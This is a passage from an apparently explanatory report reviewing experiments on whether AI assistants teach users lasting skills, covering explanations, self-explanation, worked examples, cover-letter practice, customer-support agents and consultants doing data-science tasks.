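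People who spent a larger share of the 20 minutes working alone improved more. Each extra minute alone was associated with 1.5 percent higher accuracy and 2.5 percent less time per puzzle in the last phase. The number of help requests did not predict performance once the researchers adjusted for starting ability. However, the plausible range for the effect of time alone barely excluded zero, and it included zero when the researchers added the price groups to the model. Participants also chose how long to work alone. That trying first and asking later helps people learn is a reasonable hypothesis from this study, but testing it would require randomising how long people must wait before the help button works.

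### "Carry over" or "learning"

In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026) ran a larger online experiment with 1,174 adults in Argentina, using a task closer to office work. Participants read an email from an imaginary boss and a short report about a business in trouble, and had to reply with a diagnosis and a proposed solution. About half, chosen at random, could use an assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Immediately afterwards, everyone answered three questions about the case without using AI. For one, they had to give the root cause of the problem in their own words, and the other two were multiple-choice.

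While AI was available, it raised the scores of less educated people by 1.24 SD and those of more educated people by 0.83 SD, narrowing the gap between them from 0.55 to 0.14 SD. On the questions without AI, the less educated people who had used it scored 0.17 SD higher than similar people who had worked alone, about a seventh of their assisted gain. For the more educated, the difference was 0.07 SD, too small to distinguish from zero. On average, the assistant did no detectable harm in the first minutes after people lost access to it.

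Cruces and colleagues write that the gains "carry over" and avoid the word "learning", because participants never faced a new task and the questions followed immediately. Their other results support this caution. The gain came entirely from the question about the root cause, and on the multiple-choice questions people who had used AI did no better than the others. Among the less educated, 84 percent of those with AI had already named the root cause correctly in their reply, against 50 percent of those without. Many more of those with AI could therefore repeat a correct answer from a few minutes earlier, even if they couldn't diagnose another business.

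The researchers wrote three versions of the task with the same structure, set in a cafeteria, a food delivery service and an appliance store. They could have tested near transfer by giving each person a second version a week later, without AI. They also gave no skill pretest, so the experiment compares groups but can't show whether anyone improved. An estimated 13 percent of the control group used AI against the rules, so the measured effects are probably too small.

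Cruces and colleagues also analyzed people who had asked the assistant for help with a large share of the task. Those who spent more time than the median participant scored 0.73 SD on the later questions, and those who spent less scored 0.07, although the two groups' assisted replies were equally good. As with solo share, people chose how long to spend, and more capable or conscientious people may have spent longer.

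### A protocol for people who check claims

Trattner (2026), in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*, proposes a design that would test for learning. It concerns tools that help people judge whether online claims are true, but a firm could adapt it to contract clauses or code. After a baseline test, participants practise in one of four randomly assigned ways:

- The AI gives its verdict and explanation first.
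- The AI shows the evidence, waits for the user's own judgment and then gives the same verdict and explanation.
- Users check similar claims without AI.
- Users do something unrelated for the same length of time.

One or two weeks later, they all judge new claims without AI.

The test includes two groups without AI because whether the assistant taught anything depends on the comparison. In Trattner's invented example, people who practised with AI later judge 70 percent of claims correctly, as do people who practised alone, while people who did not practise judge 60 percent correctly. Practising with AI therefore produced a ten-point gain over no practice but no gain over practising alone. Both results are accurate, so a vendor or a sceptic could quote whichever suits them. For a firm, the better comparison is with what its staff would do without the assistant.

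Trattner separates this delayed effect from how much the tool helps while people are using it. A short test after practice measures that help by giving people the assistant on a randomly chosen set of new claims and not on the rest. Because the test is also practice, Trattner suggests giving it to only a random part of each group, if there are enough people.

The protocol also uses different claims at each stage and, where possible, rotates the sets between participants so that the easy claims don't all fall in one stage. The delayed test covers near and far transfer, with an intermediate level for claims on the same subject that need a different type of evidence. A test can't show whether people learn to catch an assistant's errors if the assistant is always right, as it was in the logic puzzles. A firm that wants its staff to review AI output should therefore include some wrong advice in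 the exercises.

Nobody has yet shown that the full protocol works, and Trattner uses his own study to illustrate what can go wrong. In the study, 552 American adults practised judging health claims, and 474 returned about eight days later to judge new ones. In a short test right after practice, participants with AI judged four claims with help and then four without. Accuracy fell from 89 to 69 percent in the answer-first group and from 92 to 64 percent in the evidence-first group. The unaided claims always came last, so tiredness or practice could explain part of the change. Every group practised, so we can't tell whether anyone had learned. When participants returned, the answer-first group was slightly ahead, but the data could not establish or rule out a difference.

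### Asking people whether they learned

A survey is much cheaper than any of these tests, and many pilots stop there. But an assistant makes work go smoothly, which feels like learning. In *The economist behind the ‘China shock’ says AI is a paradoxical ‘skill-disequalizer’*, Lichtenberg (2026) reports that Autor warns young professionals of an "illusion of competence". People can even be wrong about plain facts. The eight participants whom Wu and colleagues removed had misreported whether they used the assistant, within about an hour of using it.

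Beliefs about learning are sometimes fairly accurate. At the end of the undergraduate experiment, students estimated how much AI had changed their test scores, or would have changed them. The average estimate was close to the measured effect among students with access, but too high among those without it. A buyer who has not yet tried an assistant is in the same position as the students without access. Even an accurate average is little help to a manager who needs to know which of twenty people can do the work alone.

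Satisfaction is an even weaker guide, since it can rise whether or not people learn. The students with AI enjoyed the task more and also learned more, but people can also enjoy a task just because it takes less effort. People may learn more from a demanding interface but enjoy it less, which is why Trattner keeps satisfaction as a secondary outcome. Satisfaction is still worth asking about, because staff will soon stop using an assistant they dislike.

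Self-assessment is more informative when the firm can check it against a result. Trattner suggests asking people how likely each of their answers is to be right, then squaring the difference between that probability and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong). Someone who is 60 percent sure of a wrong answer gets a penalty of 0.36, and someone who is 95 percent sure gets 0.90. An analyst who signs off the regional figures may do more damage through misplaced confidence than through ignorance, because she will not recheck a total she is sure of.

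## Explaining causes and principles

The main argument for an assistant that explains is that a mental model should help with new problems, such as February's spreadsheet, where a memorised procedure fails. A mental model takes longer to acquire, but it also lets a person rebuild a step she has forgotten and notice when advice can't be right. It may also stay useful longer, because a new version of a program can make written steps obsolete without much changing how the program works.

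### Two freezes with one cause

Suppose a warehouse keeps its stock records in a program that does only one thing at a time. When a request has to wait for the database, the program sets it aside and goes on to the next, so it can usually answer forty people within a fraction of a second. Then a developer adds a page that fetches a supplier's current prices. On some mornings the whole system now freezes for twenty seconds at a time, including pages unrelated to prices. The developer pastes the code into an AI assistant and asks for a fix.

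The assistant could give him a patch that replaces `requests.get(url)` with `await client.get(url)` in the line that contacts the supplier. He would paste it in and the freezes would stop.

It could also explain the cause. The supplier's server sometimes takes twenty seconds to reply, and `requests.get` holds the program until it does, so everybody else's request has to wait. The program can switch to other requests only at an `await`, so any code that runs for a long time without reaching one will freeze the system for everyone.

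Three months later the system starts freezing at four every afternoon, because an accounts clerk has begun exporting the year's stock movements at that time and the program spends fifteen seconds adding up two million rows. A developer who has only the patch will look for another slow call to an outside server and find none. If he suspects the export and adds `await` there too, the freezing continues, because the program never waits for anything while it adds up the rows and so has no chance to do other work.

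A developer who understood the first freeze can ask what keeps the program busy at four o'clock. He can also test his idea, because if he is right, even a page with a single line of text should hang during an export. If it does, he can move the calculation into a separate process, a remedy the patch didn't include. If the page loads at once, he has to look for another cause.

### Shooting at a target under water

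The two freezes share almost no code, but on Edward Thorndike's theory of learning, the explanation could still help the developer with the second. Thorndike, an American psychologist, argued in 1903 that practice at one task improves another only as far as the two share identical elements. Practising addition helps with multiplication, for example, because multiplication includes addition. He counted general principles among these elements, and the same principle applies to both freezes.

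Charles Judd, another American psychologist, described an experiment on this in 1908. Light bends as it leaves water, so an object under water isn't where it appears to be. Fifth- and sixth-grade boys threw small darts at an underwater target. One group first learned the theory of refraction, while the other learned only by throwing. With the target twelve inches deep, both groups did about equally well, because both had to learn to handle the dart. When the depth changed to four inches, the boys who knew the theory adjusted quickly and the others kept making large errors. Later writers quoted this result widely, but Judd didn't report the scores, the number of boys or the details of the explanation, so we can't tell how large the difference was.

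Gordon Hendrickson and William Schroeder tried again in 1941 with 90 eighth-grade boys. Darts tended to bounce off the water, so the boys fired an air gun. Each boy had to find the right aim with the target six inches deep, then two inches deep. A third of the boys got no explanation, and another third read a short text on refraction with a diagram. The rest read the same text plus one sentence explaining that the deeper the water is, the farther an object lies from its image.

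The target appeared about 3.1 inches from its true position under six inches of water, and about 1.0 inch from it under two inches. A boy who had only learned to aim three inches low would therefore miss by two inches in the shallower water, and only shots within 0.7 inches of the centre counted as hits.

| Group | Shots needed at six inches | Shots needed at two inches | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
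| No explanation | 9.1 | 6.0 | 3.1 |
| Explanation | 8.5 | 5.4 | 3.1 |
| Explanation with the sentence about depth | 7.7 | 4.6 | 3.1 |

Boys with the fuller explanation learned fastest at both depths. At two inches, they were about 0.6 SD ahead of the boys with no explanation, a difference that chance would seldom produce. Boys with the shorter explanation were about 0.3 SD ahead, which could easily be chance. The added sentence may have helped the boys as much as the rest of the text, perhaps because it explained how to change their aim.

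The last column fits poorly with the usual reading of Judd. All three groups improved by about three shots when the depth changed, so the explanation gave the boys an early advantage but did not clearly increase transfer. In proportional terms, the boys with the fullest explanation improved most, by 40 percent compared with 34 percent for those given none, but such a small difference is weak support for a theory.

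### What the explanation has to contain

Kieras and Bovair (1984) measured other effects of explanation in experiments with a control panel. In the first, 40 people learned to operate a small panel with switches, buttons and four indicator lights, with the aim of making one of the lights flash. Everyone memorised the same ten procedures, two for normal operation and eight for malfunctions. Half of them first studied a diagram and a description that presented the device as a weapon on the spaceship in *Star Trek*. In this description, power flowed from the ship to a booster, then to two accumulators, and from whichever accumulator the operator selected to the weapon. They had to pass a quiz on this before learning the procedures.

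People who had studied the device learned each procedure in 194 seconds on average, against 270 for the others. A week later they got 78 percent of the test trials right, against 71 percent for the others. Some memorised procedures contained needless steps, which the people who understood the device left out 48 percent of the time, against 16 percent for the others.

But studying the device had taken them 1,141 seconds, and they saved only about 760 seconds over the ten procedures. At 76 seconds saved per procedure, they would have needed to learn about fifteen procedures to make up the time spent studying. With a device that has only two or three procedures, learners might never make up that time. Kieras and Bovair give the example of the telephone, which almost everyone can use without knowing how the network connects a call.

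In the second experiment, ten people had to work out the procedures for themselves while thinking aloud. The five with the diagram took an average of 7.4 actions to find their first procedure, which required at least 7. Four of the five without it started with a procedure that required only 5 actions, but they took an average of 26 to find it. When the device began to malfunction, people without the diagram tried 23 actions per situation, compared with 9 for those who had it. Some of the people without the diagram suspected the experimenters of changing the rules.

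By their third round, though, the people without the diagram had worked out by trial and error how to do the task in only about 8 actions, as few as the others had needed in their second. The explanation mainly saved the group with the diagram from having to search for a procedure. Such searching does little harm on a laboratory panel, but much more on a stock system that forty people are trying to use.

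In a follow-up experiment with 30 people, Kieras separated the parts of the description. Twenty people learned which control was on which power path, half of them with the spaceship story and half without. Five others read only an account of the weapon's imaginary physics, with antimatter, dilithium crystals and collapsing "energon rings". This account was about as long as the other descriptions and also came with a diagram and a quiz. The last five had no description.

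People who knew the connections needed 6.3 actions per situation, with or without the story. Those who had studied only the physics needed 17.7, and those with no description needed 24.3. Kieras found no reliable benefit from studying the physics, although with only five people per group he could easily have missed a moderate one.

This result narrows the case for explaining principles. Kieras and Bovair conclude that knowing how a device works helps only if the user can infer from it what to do. Their diagram helped even though it was superficial and left out how the booster worked. The physics sounded profound but gave people nothing to act on. For the frozen stock system, an essay on how operating systems divide processor time could be correct and still leave the developer stuck at four o'clock.

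A buyer can judge an assistant by the same criterion. After reading its explanation of one fault, people should be able to say what they would check if a related fault occurred. If they can only repeat the explanation, it was probably the wrong one to give.

### Explanations that arrive with an answer

The boys with the air gun had to use the explanation, because nobody told them where to aim. An AI assistant usually gives the answer along with the explanation. Gajos and Mamykina (2022), in *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?*, tested whether that changes what people learn. In their online experiments, people looked at pictures of two meals and chose the one with more fat, carbohydrate, protein or fibre. Each fact about food applied to three questions about different meals. One measured what people already knew, one came with help, and one measured what they had learned. The help came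 from a simulated AI that was always right. A typical explanation was that avocados are a significant source of fat.

Gajos and Mamykina measured improvement as a share of the improvement possible. Someone who goes from 50 to 75 percent correct has made half of that improvement, a score of 0.5. The last column of the table shows results for facts on which the same people had no AI help and were told only "Correct" or "Not quite" after answering.

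| Help from the AI | Improvement with help | Later improvement without help | Later improvement after right-or-wrong feedback only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer and explanation | 0.34 | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| User's own answer first, then the AI's answer and explanation | 0.39 | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| Explanation only | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.14 |

All three kinds of help improved decisions at the time, but only the explanation without an answer taught people measurably more than being told whether they were right. To benefit from it, they had to connect the fact about avocados to the two meals in front of them. When the screen also showed an answer, they could follow it and ignore the explanation.

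Surprisingly, people learned little when they gave their own answer before seeing the AI's. In another condition of the same experiment, people also answered first, then heard whether they were right and read the same explanation, with no AI involved. Their later improvement was 0.35. Gajos and Mamykina suggest that people may examine feedback on their performance more carefully than optional advice, or that they accepted or rejected the AI's answer without thinking about its reasons. The instructions had also told people that the AI could be wrong. To learn from an explanation, people may need a reason to use it, such as a choice still to make or a mistake to understand.

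Each row of the table comes from a separate experiment. Most participants in the first were unpaid volunteers and most in the third were paid, but a repeat of the third with about 300 new volunteers gave the same result. The screen design is a possible weakness, because green arrows pointed to the explanation in the explanation-only version and to the answer in the others. The study also tested people within minutes and taught facts about food, which are simpler than the cause of a frozen program, so it is better evidence about whether people absorb an explanation than about how far a principle transfers. People who enjoy demanding thinking gained more from explanations alone than others did (0.39 against 0.26), so showing only explanations may widen differences within a team.

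Explained help seems to work better in mathematics. In 2023 Harsh Kumar and co-authors gave about 1,200 people practice problems online. Some saw only the correct answer, and others also saw an explanation written by a language model that is now long out of date. Those who saw explanations later did better on new problems, and the benefit was largest when they had attempted the practice problem first. The answer to one mathematics problem seldom helps with the next, so these learners may have had more reason to read the explanations.

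The evidence on explanations from current models is weaker because it is mostly correlational. Li and colleagues used GPT-5.5 in their board-game studies and always gave it the best next move, so that the form of its help would vary more than its quality. Later unaided play had a correlation of 0.23 with the assistant's explanations and −0.24 with the moves it supplied. Each correlation accounts for only 5 or 6 percent of the variation in how players ranked, and what players asked influenced the kind of help they received.

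### Explaining why the other option is wrong

An assistant that must give an answer can still choose what to explain about it. Most systems give reasons for their recommendation, but someone with another option in mind wants to know why that option is worse. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2024) compares the usual kind of explanation, which it calls unilateral, with a contrastive kind that addresses the user's likely alternative.

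In an online experiment, participants chose the best exercise for fictional people such as Natalie, a 62-year-old who wants to build muscle and become more flexible. The AI recommended pilates for her. The unilateral explanation listed everything in favour of pilates, including its intensity, its benefits and the option of doing it indoors in a group. The contrastive explanation was that many people would choose resistance training, which may build muscle better, but that pilates does more for flexibility. It left out whatever the two exercises had in common.

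The researchers trained a model on people's earlier choices to predict the mistake. A second model picked the best exercise, and the researchers compared the predicted choice with the best one to find the differences. A language model then turned these differences into sentences and filled in small gaps of common knowledge.

The experiment randomly assigned 628 people to five groups. Explanations that contrasted the AI's answer with a predicted mistake improved people's later unaided decisions significantly more than unilateral explanations did, and people's assisted decisions were no less accurate. When the AI contrasted its answer with a randomly chosen exercise, people learned less, but the difference was only marginally significant. In another group, people made their own choice before the AI explained why its recommendation was better. They learned about as much as people who saw the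 predicted mistake, but felt less competent and less in control.

These results complicate the lesson from the meal experiment, where people learned nothing measurable from an explanation that came with an answer. Gajos and Mamykina also designed their explanations to be contrastive, but with two meals to choose from, an explanation could leave the rejected one unmentioned. Buçinca and colleagues named the likely wrong choice and acknowledged what was good about it. Naming the mistake may make people think, but the tasks differed in other ways too. The experiment also tested people soon afterwards, so we don't know whether the advantage lasts.

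A contrastive explanation of the first freeze would start from the fix the developer probably has in mind, which might be a more powerful server. A faster server would not make the supplier reply any sooner, and the program would still do nothing else while it waited. An employer could collect such mistakes from past support requests. But a single prediction for everyone will sometimes be wrong, and a developer who never considered buying a server would have to read why it wouldn't help.

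### When a clear explanation misleads

People can follow an explanation without being able to use or even reproduce it. In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets. People rated their understanding lower after trying to write out how the devices worked. Rozenblit and Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth. Fluent text from an assistant could strengthen the illusion, because nothing in a smooth paragraph makes readers stop and notice gaps in their understanding.

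A quiz on the text might not reveal the problem. The people who read about energon rings passed their quiz but then needed nearly three times as many actions as those who knew what was connected to what. Asking the developer to define `await` would be a similarly weak test.

Explanations can also be wrong, and a false principle may do more damage than a bad patch because people will apply it again. Trattner cites research in which a language model's imperfect fact-checks made people worse at telling true headlines from false ones while they were using them. Gajos and Mamykina note evidence that explanations may make people more likely to follow an AI's recommendation when they shouldn't. Assistants now make fewer mistakes than the ones in those studies, which lowers the risk each time but also gives people less reason to check.

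Even a correct explanation can lead to wrong conclusions. In Kieras and Bovair's first experiment, people who had studied the device made fewer errors overall, but 28 percent of their errors were failures to press the firing button, compared with 5 percent for the others. They had wrongly concluded that the device could not work, so they didn't try. A developer who thinks every freeze comes from one long-running piece of code could make a similar mistake when the cause is actually two requests each waiting for something the other holds.

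Still, an explanation gives the user something to check. From the patch for the first freeze, the developer can predict only that the freezing will stop. From the explanation, he can also predict that a page with a single line of text will hang during a long calculation, which he can test in a minute. This protects him only if he runs the test, and the experiment with the meals suggests that many people will not even use the explanation once they have an answer.

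### Asking the user to explain

An assistant can respond to these objections by having the user do some of the explaining. Psychologists call it self-explanation when learners put into words why a step works or how a new fact fits with what they already know. This is hard to do without reading the material, and trying exposes gaps that reading alone can hide.

The evidence for self-explanation is broader than the evidence for any particular kind of AI explanation. Li and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 64 studies, which found that prompting learners to explain things to themselves moderately improved learning across many kinds of instruction. Learners' own explanations were sometimes more effective than those provided by teachers or materials. Li and colleagues also cite research on computer tutors in which students who had to explain their steps understood more, and were better at applying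 what they learned to new problems, than students who used a similar tutor without this requirement.

In their own studies, reasoning aloud in the chat correlated with later unaided play (0.36) more strongly than the assistant's explanations did. This fits the same idea, though it doesn't show cause and effect.

The 1941 experiment suggests how the two kinds of explanation could work together. Hendrickson and Schroeder noticed that a typical boy missed for a while and then suddenly found the right aim, whether or not he had read about refraction. Boys who had read about it seemed to find the aim sooner, but each still had to work out where to point the gun.

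After the first freeze, an assistant could ask, "Why did the stock page hang too, even though it never contacts the supplier?" If the developer answers that the server ran out of memory, the assistant knows which misconception to correct and doesn't have to predict one. It can explain why a memory shortage would not produce freezes that end as soon as the supplier replies. It could then ask what would happen if somebody exported two million rows, giving the developer a chance to apply the principle before the second freeze.

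Self-explanation also has drawbacks. Most of the research comes from instruction, where people expect to spend effort on learning, but a developer with forty colleagues waiting will not welcome a question. He should install the patch first and think about the cause once the system is running. A complete beginner can't explain the freeze and needs other help first. The assistant must also correct wrong answers, or the user may remember his mistake.

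Three minutes spent on the question are worthwhile for a developer who maintains the system every day if they have even a one-in-ten chance of saving him an hour's search later. A colleague covering for him during a week's holiday may need only the patch.

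## Showing worked examples

Much of the help people get at work comes without an explanation. For example, someone pastes in a clumsy email, and the assistant returns a better one. The writer may still learn from it by comparing it with the original and imitating the parts that look better. Research on examples, most of it older than AI assistants, gives some reason to expect this, at least for people new to a task.

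### Why reading a solution can teach more than finding one

In 1985 the educational psychologists John Sweller and Graham Cooper had some students practise algebra by solving equations, while others studied a solution written out line by line and then solved a similar equation. The students who studied examples did better afterwards. Researchers have since found this worked-example effect in many other subjects.

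Suppose the task is to find *a* when (a + b)/c = d. The solution takes two lines:

a + b = cd

a = cd − b

A student who has never seen this kind of problem has to keep several things in mind at once, including the equation, the form it should end up in and the moves that have already failed. Working memory, which holds what a person is currently thinking about, has room for only a few items. Searching for a solution can fill it, so that the student reaches the answer but remembers little about how they got there. A student who reads the two-line worked solution has room to notice the pattern, which is to undo the division first and then the addition. This account of learning is called cognitive load theory.

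The order of examples and problems matters too. In a 2011 experiment, Tamara van Gog and co-authors taught novices to find faults in electrical circuits. Those who saw an example before each problem did better than those who tried a problem before each example, and they reported less mental effort.

A worked example has to show the steps. A student who saw only `a = cd − b` would have no pattern to notice. Most finished answers from an AI assistant also leave out the steps, so the research on worked examples supports them only where people can tell from the answer how to produce it.

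Examples also stop helping as people learn more. Slava Kalyuga and co-authors found that worked examples in mechanical engineering, relay circuits and programming lost their advantage with more knowledgeable learners, who often did worse with the examples than without. They called this the expertise reversal effect. Cognitive load theory explains it by the same limit on memory. An experienced analyst who reads a step-by-step guide to a formula has to match each step to what she already knows, which takes effort and teaches her nothing. Boredom could also play a part, and many of the studies measured mental load only by asking people how hard they found the task. But in a study of legal cases, which have no fixed procedure, worked examples helped both new and advanced law students. Still, an assistant that always shows every step will probably suit beginners best, which is another reason for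 fading.

### Cover letters rewritten by AI

*Coach not crutch* (Lira, 2025) directly tested the effect of showing people finished answers, in online experiments on writing cover letters. Of 150 people who read a description of the design, 65 percent predicted that practising alone would teach more than practising with AI.

The first learning experiment had 2,238 participants. Everyone improved a badly written letter as a pretest, then took a short lesson on five principles of professional writing:

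- use fewer words and ideas
- make the text easy to read
- make it easy to navigate
- use enough formatting but no more
- make it easy for the reader to respond

Participants were then randomly assigned to practise on another letter with an AI tool, practise on it without the tool, or skip practice. The tool instantly rewrote a letter according to the five principles, and people could edit the result. Finally, everyone had seven minutes to improve a new letter without AI, with a bonus for good work. Most took a similar test a day later.

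People who practised with AI wrote better unaided letters than people who practised alone, by 0.38 SD immediately afterwards and 0.41 SD the next day. They also put less effort into practising, according to their own reports and their keystroke counts. They did not think they had learned more than the others, so in this case the easier practice did not make them overconfident.

Two further experiments used the same kind of test. In one, 2,997 people wrote a cover letter alone and revised it the next day with the AI tool, with help from a professional editor, or with examples and tips from a Google search. The editors had an average of 25 years of experience and gave each person comments and a rewritten letter. In the other, some of the 2,003 participants could read an AI-rewritten letter but not edit it.

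| Comparison | Difference in unaided writing, same session | A day later |
|---|---|---|
| Practice with AI against practice alone | 0.38 SD | 0.41 SD |
| Practice alone against no practice | 0.09 SD | 0.05 SD |
| Practice with AI against an editor's help | 0.20 SD | not tested |
| Practice with AI against a Google search | 0.46 SD | not tested |
| Looking at an AI example against practice alone | 0.37 SD | 0.32 SD |

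Looking at the example took about three minutes less than practising alone and taught as much as practising with the tool. Being able to edit the letter seems to have taught people nothing more. Their edits also lowered the letters' scores in the experiment, from an average of 7.8 out of 10 for the AI's unedited letters to 6.2 for the letters handed in by people who had the tool.

The second row of the table makes the AI result less surprising. People who practised alone learned almost nothing, so the AI was compared with a weak alternative. A few minutes of rewriting, followed by one suggestion for improvement, may be poor practice. The result therefore doesn't show that an example would teach more than a well-designed exercise.

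The language model GPT-4o scored each letter on the five principles that the tool applied. Its ratings agreed fairly well with those of two human raters. A language model might favour writing like its own, but people who had practised with AI were also ahead when a second model, Claude, rated the letters. Lira also showed pairs of letters to people who knew nothing about the experiment and asked which applicant they would rather interview. Letters by people who had practised with AI were chosen 54 percent of the time, against 50 percent for letters by people who had practised alone. The advantage over professional editors disappeared in this comparison, with both groups at 51 percent. The editors may have taught things that the score did not measure.

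The scores for each principle suggest that people mostly picked up what was easy to see in the examples. In the first experiment, the unaided letters averaged 5.01 after practice with AI and 4.53 after practice alone. About 70 percent of that gap came from two principles, navigation and formatting. People can see the headings and bold type in the AI's version and use them in their next letter. The smallest gain, 0.13 SD, was in making it easy for the reader to respond, which takes more thought about what the reader has to do.

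### The lesson that came first

Every participant in these experiments, including those who only looked at an example, had taken the lesson on the five principles. The AI's letter then showed them what the principles look like in practice. We therefore can't tell how much a good finished answer would teach without any explanation.

People who took the lesson but skipped practice wrote the weakest letters, so the lesson alone was not enough either. Perhaps "use enough formatting but no more" means little until someone has seen a letter with the right amount. Lira concludes that assistants built for learning should show good examples as well as give hints and explanations. Many of them are set up never to give away an answer.

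Unlike many people at work, the participants also had a reason to study the examples, because they knew they would be tested without AI and paid for writing well on that test. Lira expects smaller gains where people are short of time and their employer rewards the finished work. Each participant used the tool only once, and the last test came a day later.

Better writers gained as much as weaker ones, so there was no sign of expertise reversal. However, probably few of the participants were experts at writing cover letters, and a professional editor might have learned nothing.

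### Suggested replies in customer support

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) provides the best evidence on longer use in a real job. It studied 5,172 support agents who answered technical questions, in chats of about 40 minutes, for a company selling business software to small firms. Most of the agents worked in the Philippines. Over several months, mainly in late 2020 and early 2021, the company gave some of them an assistant built on GPT-3, an early language model. The assistant read the conversation and suggested replies and links to technical documents. The agents could use, edit or ignore the suggestions.

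The assistant's developer had trained it on past chats labelled with their outcomes, giving extra weight to those of the best agents. Good agents tend to ask more questions before they offer a solution, to avoid spending half an hour on the wrong problem. Few of them could write down everything they do, but their chats contain it. A new agent who received a suggested question at the right moment was in effect seeing an expert's next move, usually without an explanation.

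With the assistant, agents resolved 15 percent more problems per hour on average, but the least skilled fifth improved by 36 percent and the most skilled fifth hardly at all. New agents who had the assistant from the start resolved 2.5 problems an hour after two months, while agents without it took eight to ten months to reach that rate. For the best agents, the share of problems solved and customer satisfaction both fell slightly. Brynjolfsson and colleagues propose that the assistant's suggestions distracted these agents, or that they accepted adequate replies when they could have written better ones. This resembles expertise reversal, but it concerns the quality of assisted work, not what the agents learned.

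Weaker and stronger agents also wrote more alike with the assistant. The similarity in meaning between their chats, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.55 without the assistant and 0.61 with it, and the weaker agents' writing changed more. Some of the change came from agents pasting the assistant's text into their chats, so it doesn't show that anyone had absorbed the experts' habits.

Technical failures provided a better test, because the assistant sometimes stopped working for anything from a few minutes to a few hours. During large outages, agents still finished chats 15 to 25 percent faster than they had before they got the assistant. If they had only been copying its suggestions, they should have returned to their old speed. The gain was small among agents who had used the assistant for only a month and larger among those who had used it for three months. It appeared only among agents who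 had followed many of the suggestions from the beginning. Those who had mostly ignored them had gained just as many months of experience, so ordinary experience is an unlikely explanation, though the agents who followed suggestions may also have been the keenest to learn.

The size of the effect is hard to believe. While the assistant was working, agents finished chats only 10 to 15 percent faster than before, so taken literally, the figures mean that agents sped up more during outages than when they had help. Outages were rare, which makes the estimate imprecise, and the chats during them may have been easier. Brynjolfsson and colleagues had no record of whether each of these chats solved the problem. The outages are good evidence that agents learned something, but they don't give a reliable estimate of how much.

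*Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment at the Chinese company Alibaba, found something similar within a single conversation. The assistant helped customer-service agents mainly at the start of a chat, while they identified the problem and proposed a solution. The agents were also faster later in the chat, when they no longer had the assistant. But they may not have learned anything from it, since a conversation that starts well is easier to finish.

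### Consultants who tried data science

Wiles, Krayer and colleagues, in *GenAI as an Exoskeleton*, found no such lasting gain. In spring 2024 they ran an experiment at Boston Consulting Group (BCG) in which consultants attempted work that data scientists normally do. Half could use ChatGPT, running GPT-4, and had a short training session on how to question it. The other half had a session on using Google and Stack Overflow. Each consultant attempted two of three tasks, with 90 minutes for each. The three tasks were to clean and combine two data sets in Python, find errors in a statistical analysis, and predict football results. The researchers designed the tasks so that ChatGPT would fail if a consultant just passed on the question.

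Among the 487 consultants who completed both tasks, those with ChatGPT scored 49 percentage points higher on the coding task, 20 points higher on statistics and 18 points higher on prediction. In coding they came close to the average of 44 BCG data scientists who had done the same tasks without AI. When everyone then answered five questions on coding, statistics and machine learning without ChatGPT, the consultants who had used it did no better than the others. Wiles and colleagues compare the technology to an exoskeleton, which makes people stronger only while they wear it.

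The result is convincing evidence that assisted performance differs from competence, but it is weaker evidence about learning than it seems. The consultants took no comparable test beforehand, and those without ChatGPT had spent up to three hours working on the same problems with other sources. Both groups may have learned a little, or neither. The five questions were also a crude measure. One asked for the chance of three heads in a row in coin tosses, and 91 percent of the comparison group got it right, which left almost no room for improvement. The two groups did about equally well on the Python question, but the margin of error was about 8 percentage points either way.

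### Why the support agents kept more

The two studies measured different things, which partly explains why their results differ. One measured how support agents did their everyday work during an outage. The other asked consultants about general concepts after they had worked on specific tasks, but didn't test whether they could do a similar task alone. Someone who has just cleaned two tables of customer orders with ChatGPT's help might manage a third alone and still be unable to say which algorithms are sensitive to the scale of the data.

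Repetition is probably the largest real difference. The agents with the assistant handled about 730 chats each while Brynjolfsson and colleagues observed them. Two topics, payroll and account access, made up half of all chats, and sixteen topics made up more than 90 percent. So an agent would see many good replies to nearly the same question, and could notice what they had in common. The consultants did each task once. Wiles and colleagues point out that skills need practice, and that longer use might have had a different effect. Research on worked examples doesn't settle how many are enough. In one study, a second, harder example helped people solve new problems. In another, three examples of each type were no better than one for teaching students to recognise the type.

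The agents also kept practising without help. Even when working normally, the system made no suggestion in 30 to 40 percent of chats, and agents followed only 38 percent of the suggestions they received. So they wrote most of their messages themselves between examples, much as Sweller and Cooper's students had alternated between reading solutions and finding them. The early system gave agents this practice by accident. A current assistant could draft every reply, so a company that installs one shouldn't count on the same result.

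People also need to know enough to recognise what is good about an example. Support agents had training in the product and a weekly session with a manager, and the people who wrote cover letters had taken the lesson. More than 60 percent of the consultants had never written code or knew only the basics, so working Python would have looked to them much like Python that was subtly wrong. BCG similarly warns company leaders that employees may not know enough to check their work and so may not notice when the tool is wrong. After the experiment, the consultants who had used ChatGPT rated it, on average, as more likely to solve problems it could not solve than the other consultants did.

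Finally, how much finished work reveals about how it was made depends on the kind of work. A reader can see the short sentences in a good cover letter. An agent can see that the suggested reply starts with a question, and soon learns from the customer's answer whether it was the right one to ask. The method is much harder to see in code. A consultant looking for the customers with the highest average order should remove duplicate orders before calculating the averages. A finished program does these steps in the right sequence, but she can't tell from it that the sequence matters, and a program that reversed them would also produce a plausible list of names. Lira makes the same point about the limits of the cover-letter results, since the final answer to a mathematics or programming problem doesn't reveal the procedure behind it.

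No experiment has varied these conditions one at a time, so we can only guess at their relative importance. A firm could test some of them cheaply, for instance by giving one group of juniors a lesson and finished examples, and another group only the examples.

In the meantime, the form of the help can depend on the work. Suppose the analyst with the regional sales figures also sends the regional managers a one-page summary every month. If she knows the firm's writing guidelines, she can draft the summary, ask the assistant for a better version and compare the two. She will see that the assistant's version starts with the main figure, which she had left until the fourth paragraph, and she can use that in next month's summary. The corrected formula `=B2/$B$10` looks almost the same as the one that failed, so comparing them won't teach her why the correction works. For that she needs to see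 the steps, such as what the formula becomes when she copies it down one row with and without the dollar signs.

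## What users do when both answers and explanations are on offer

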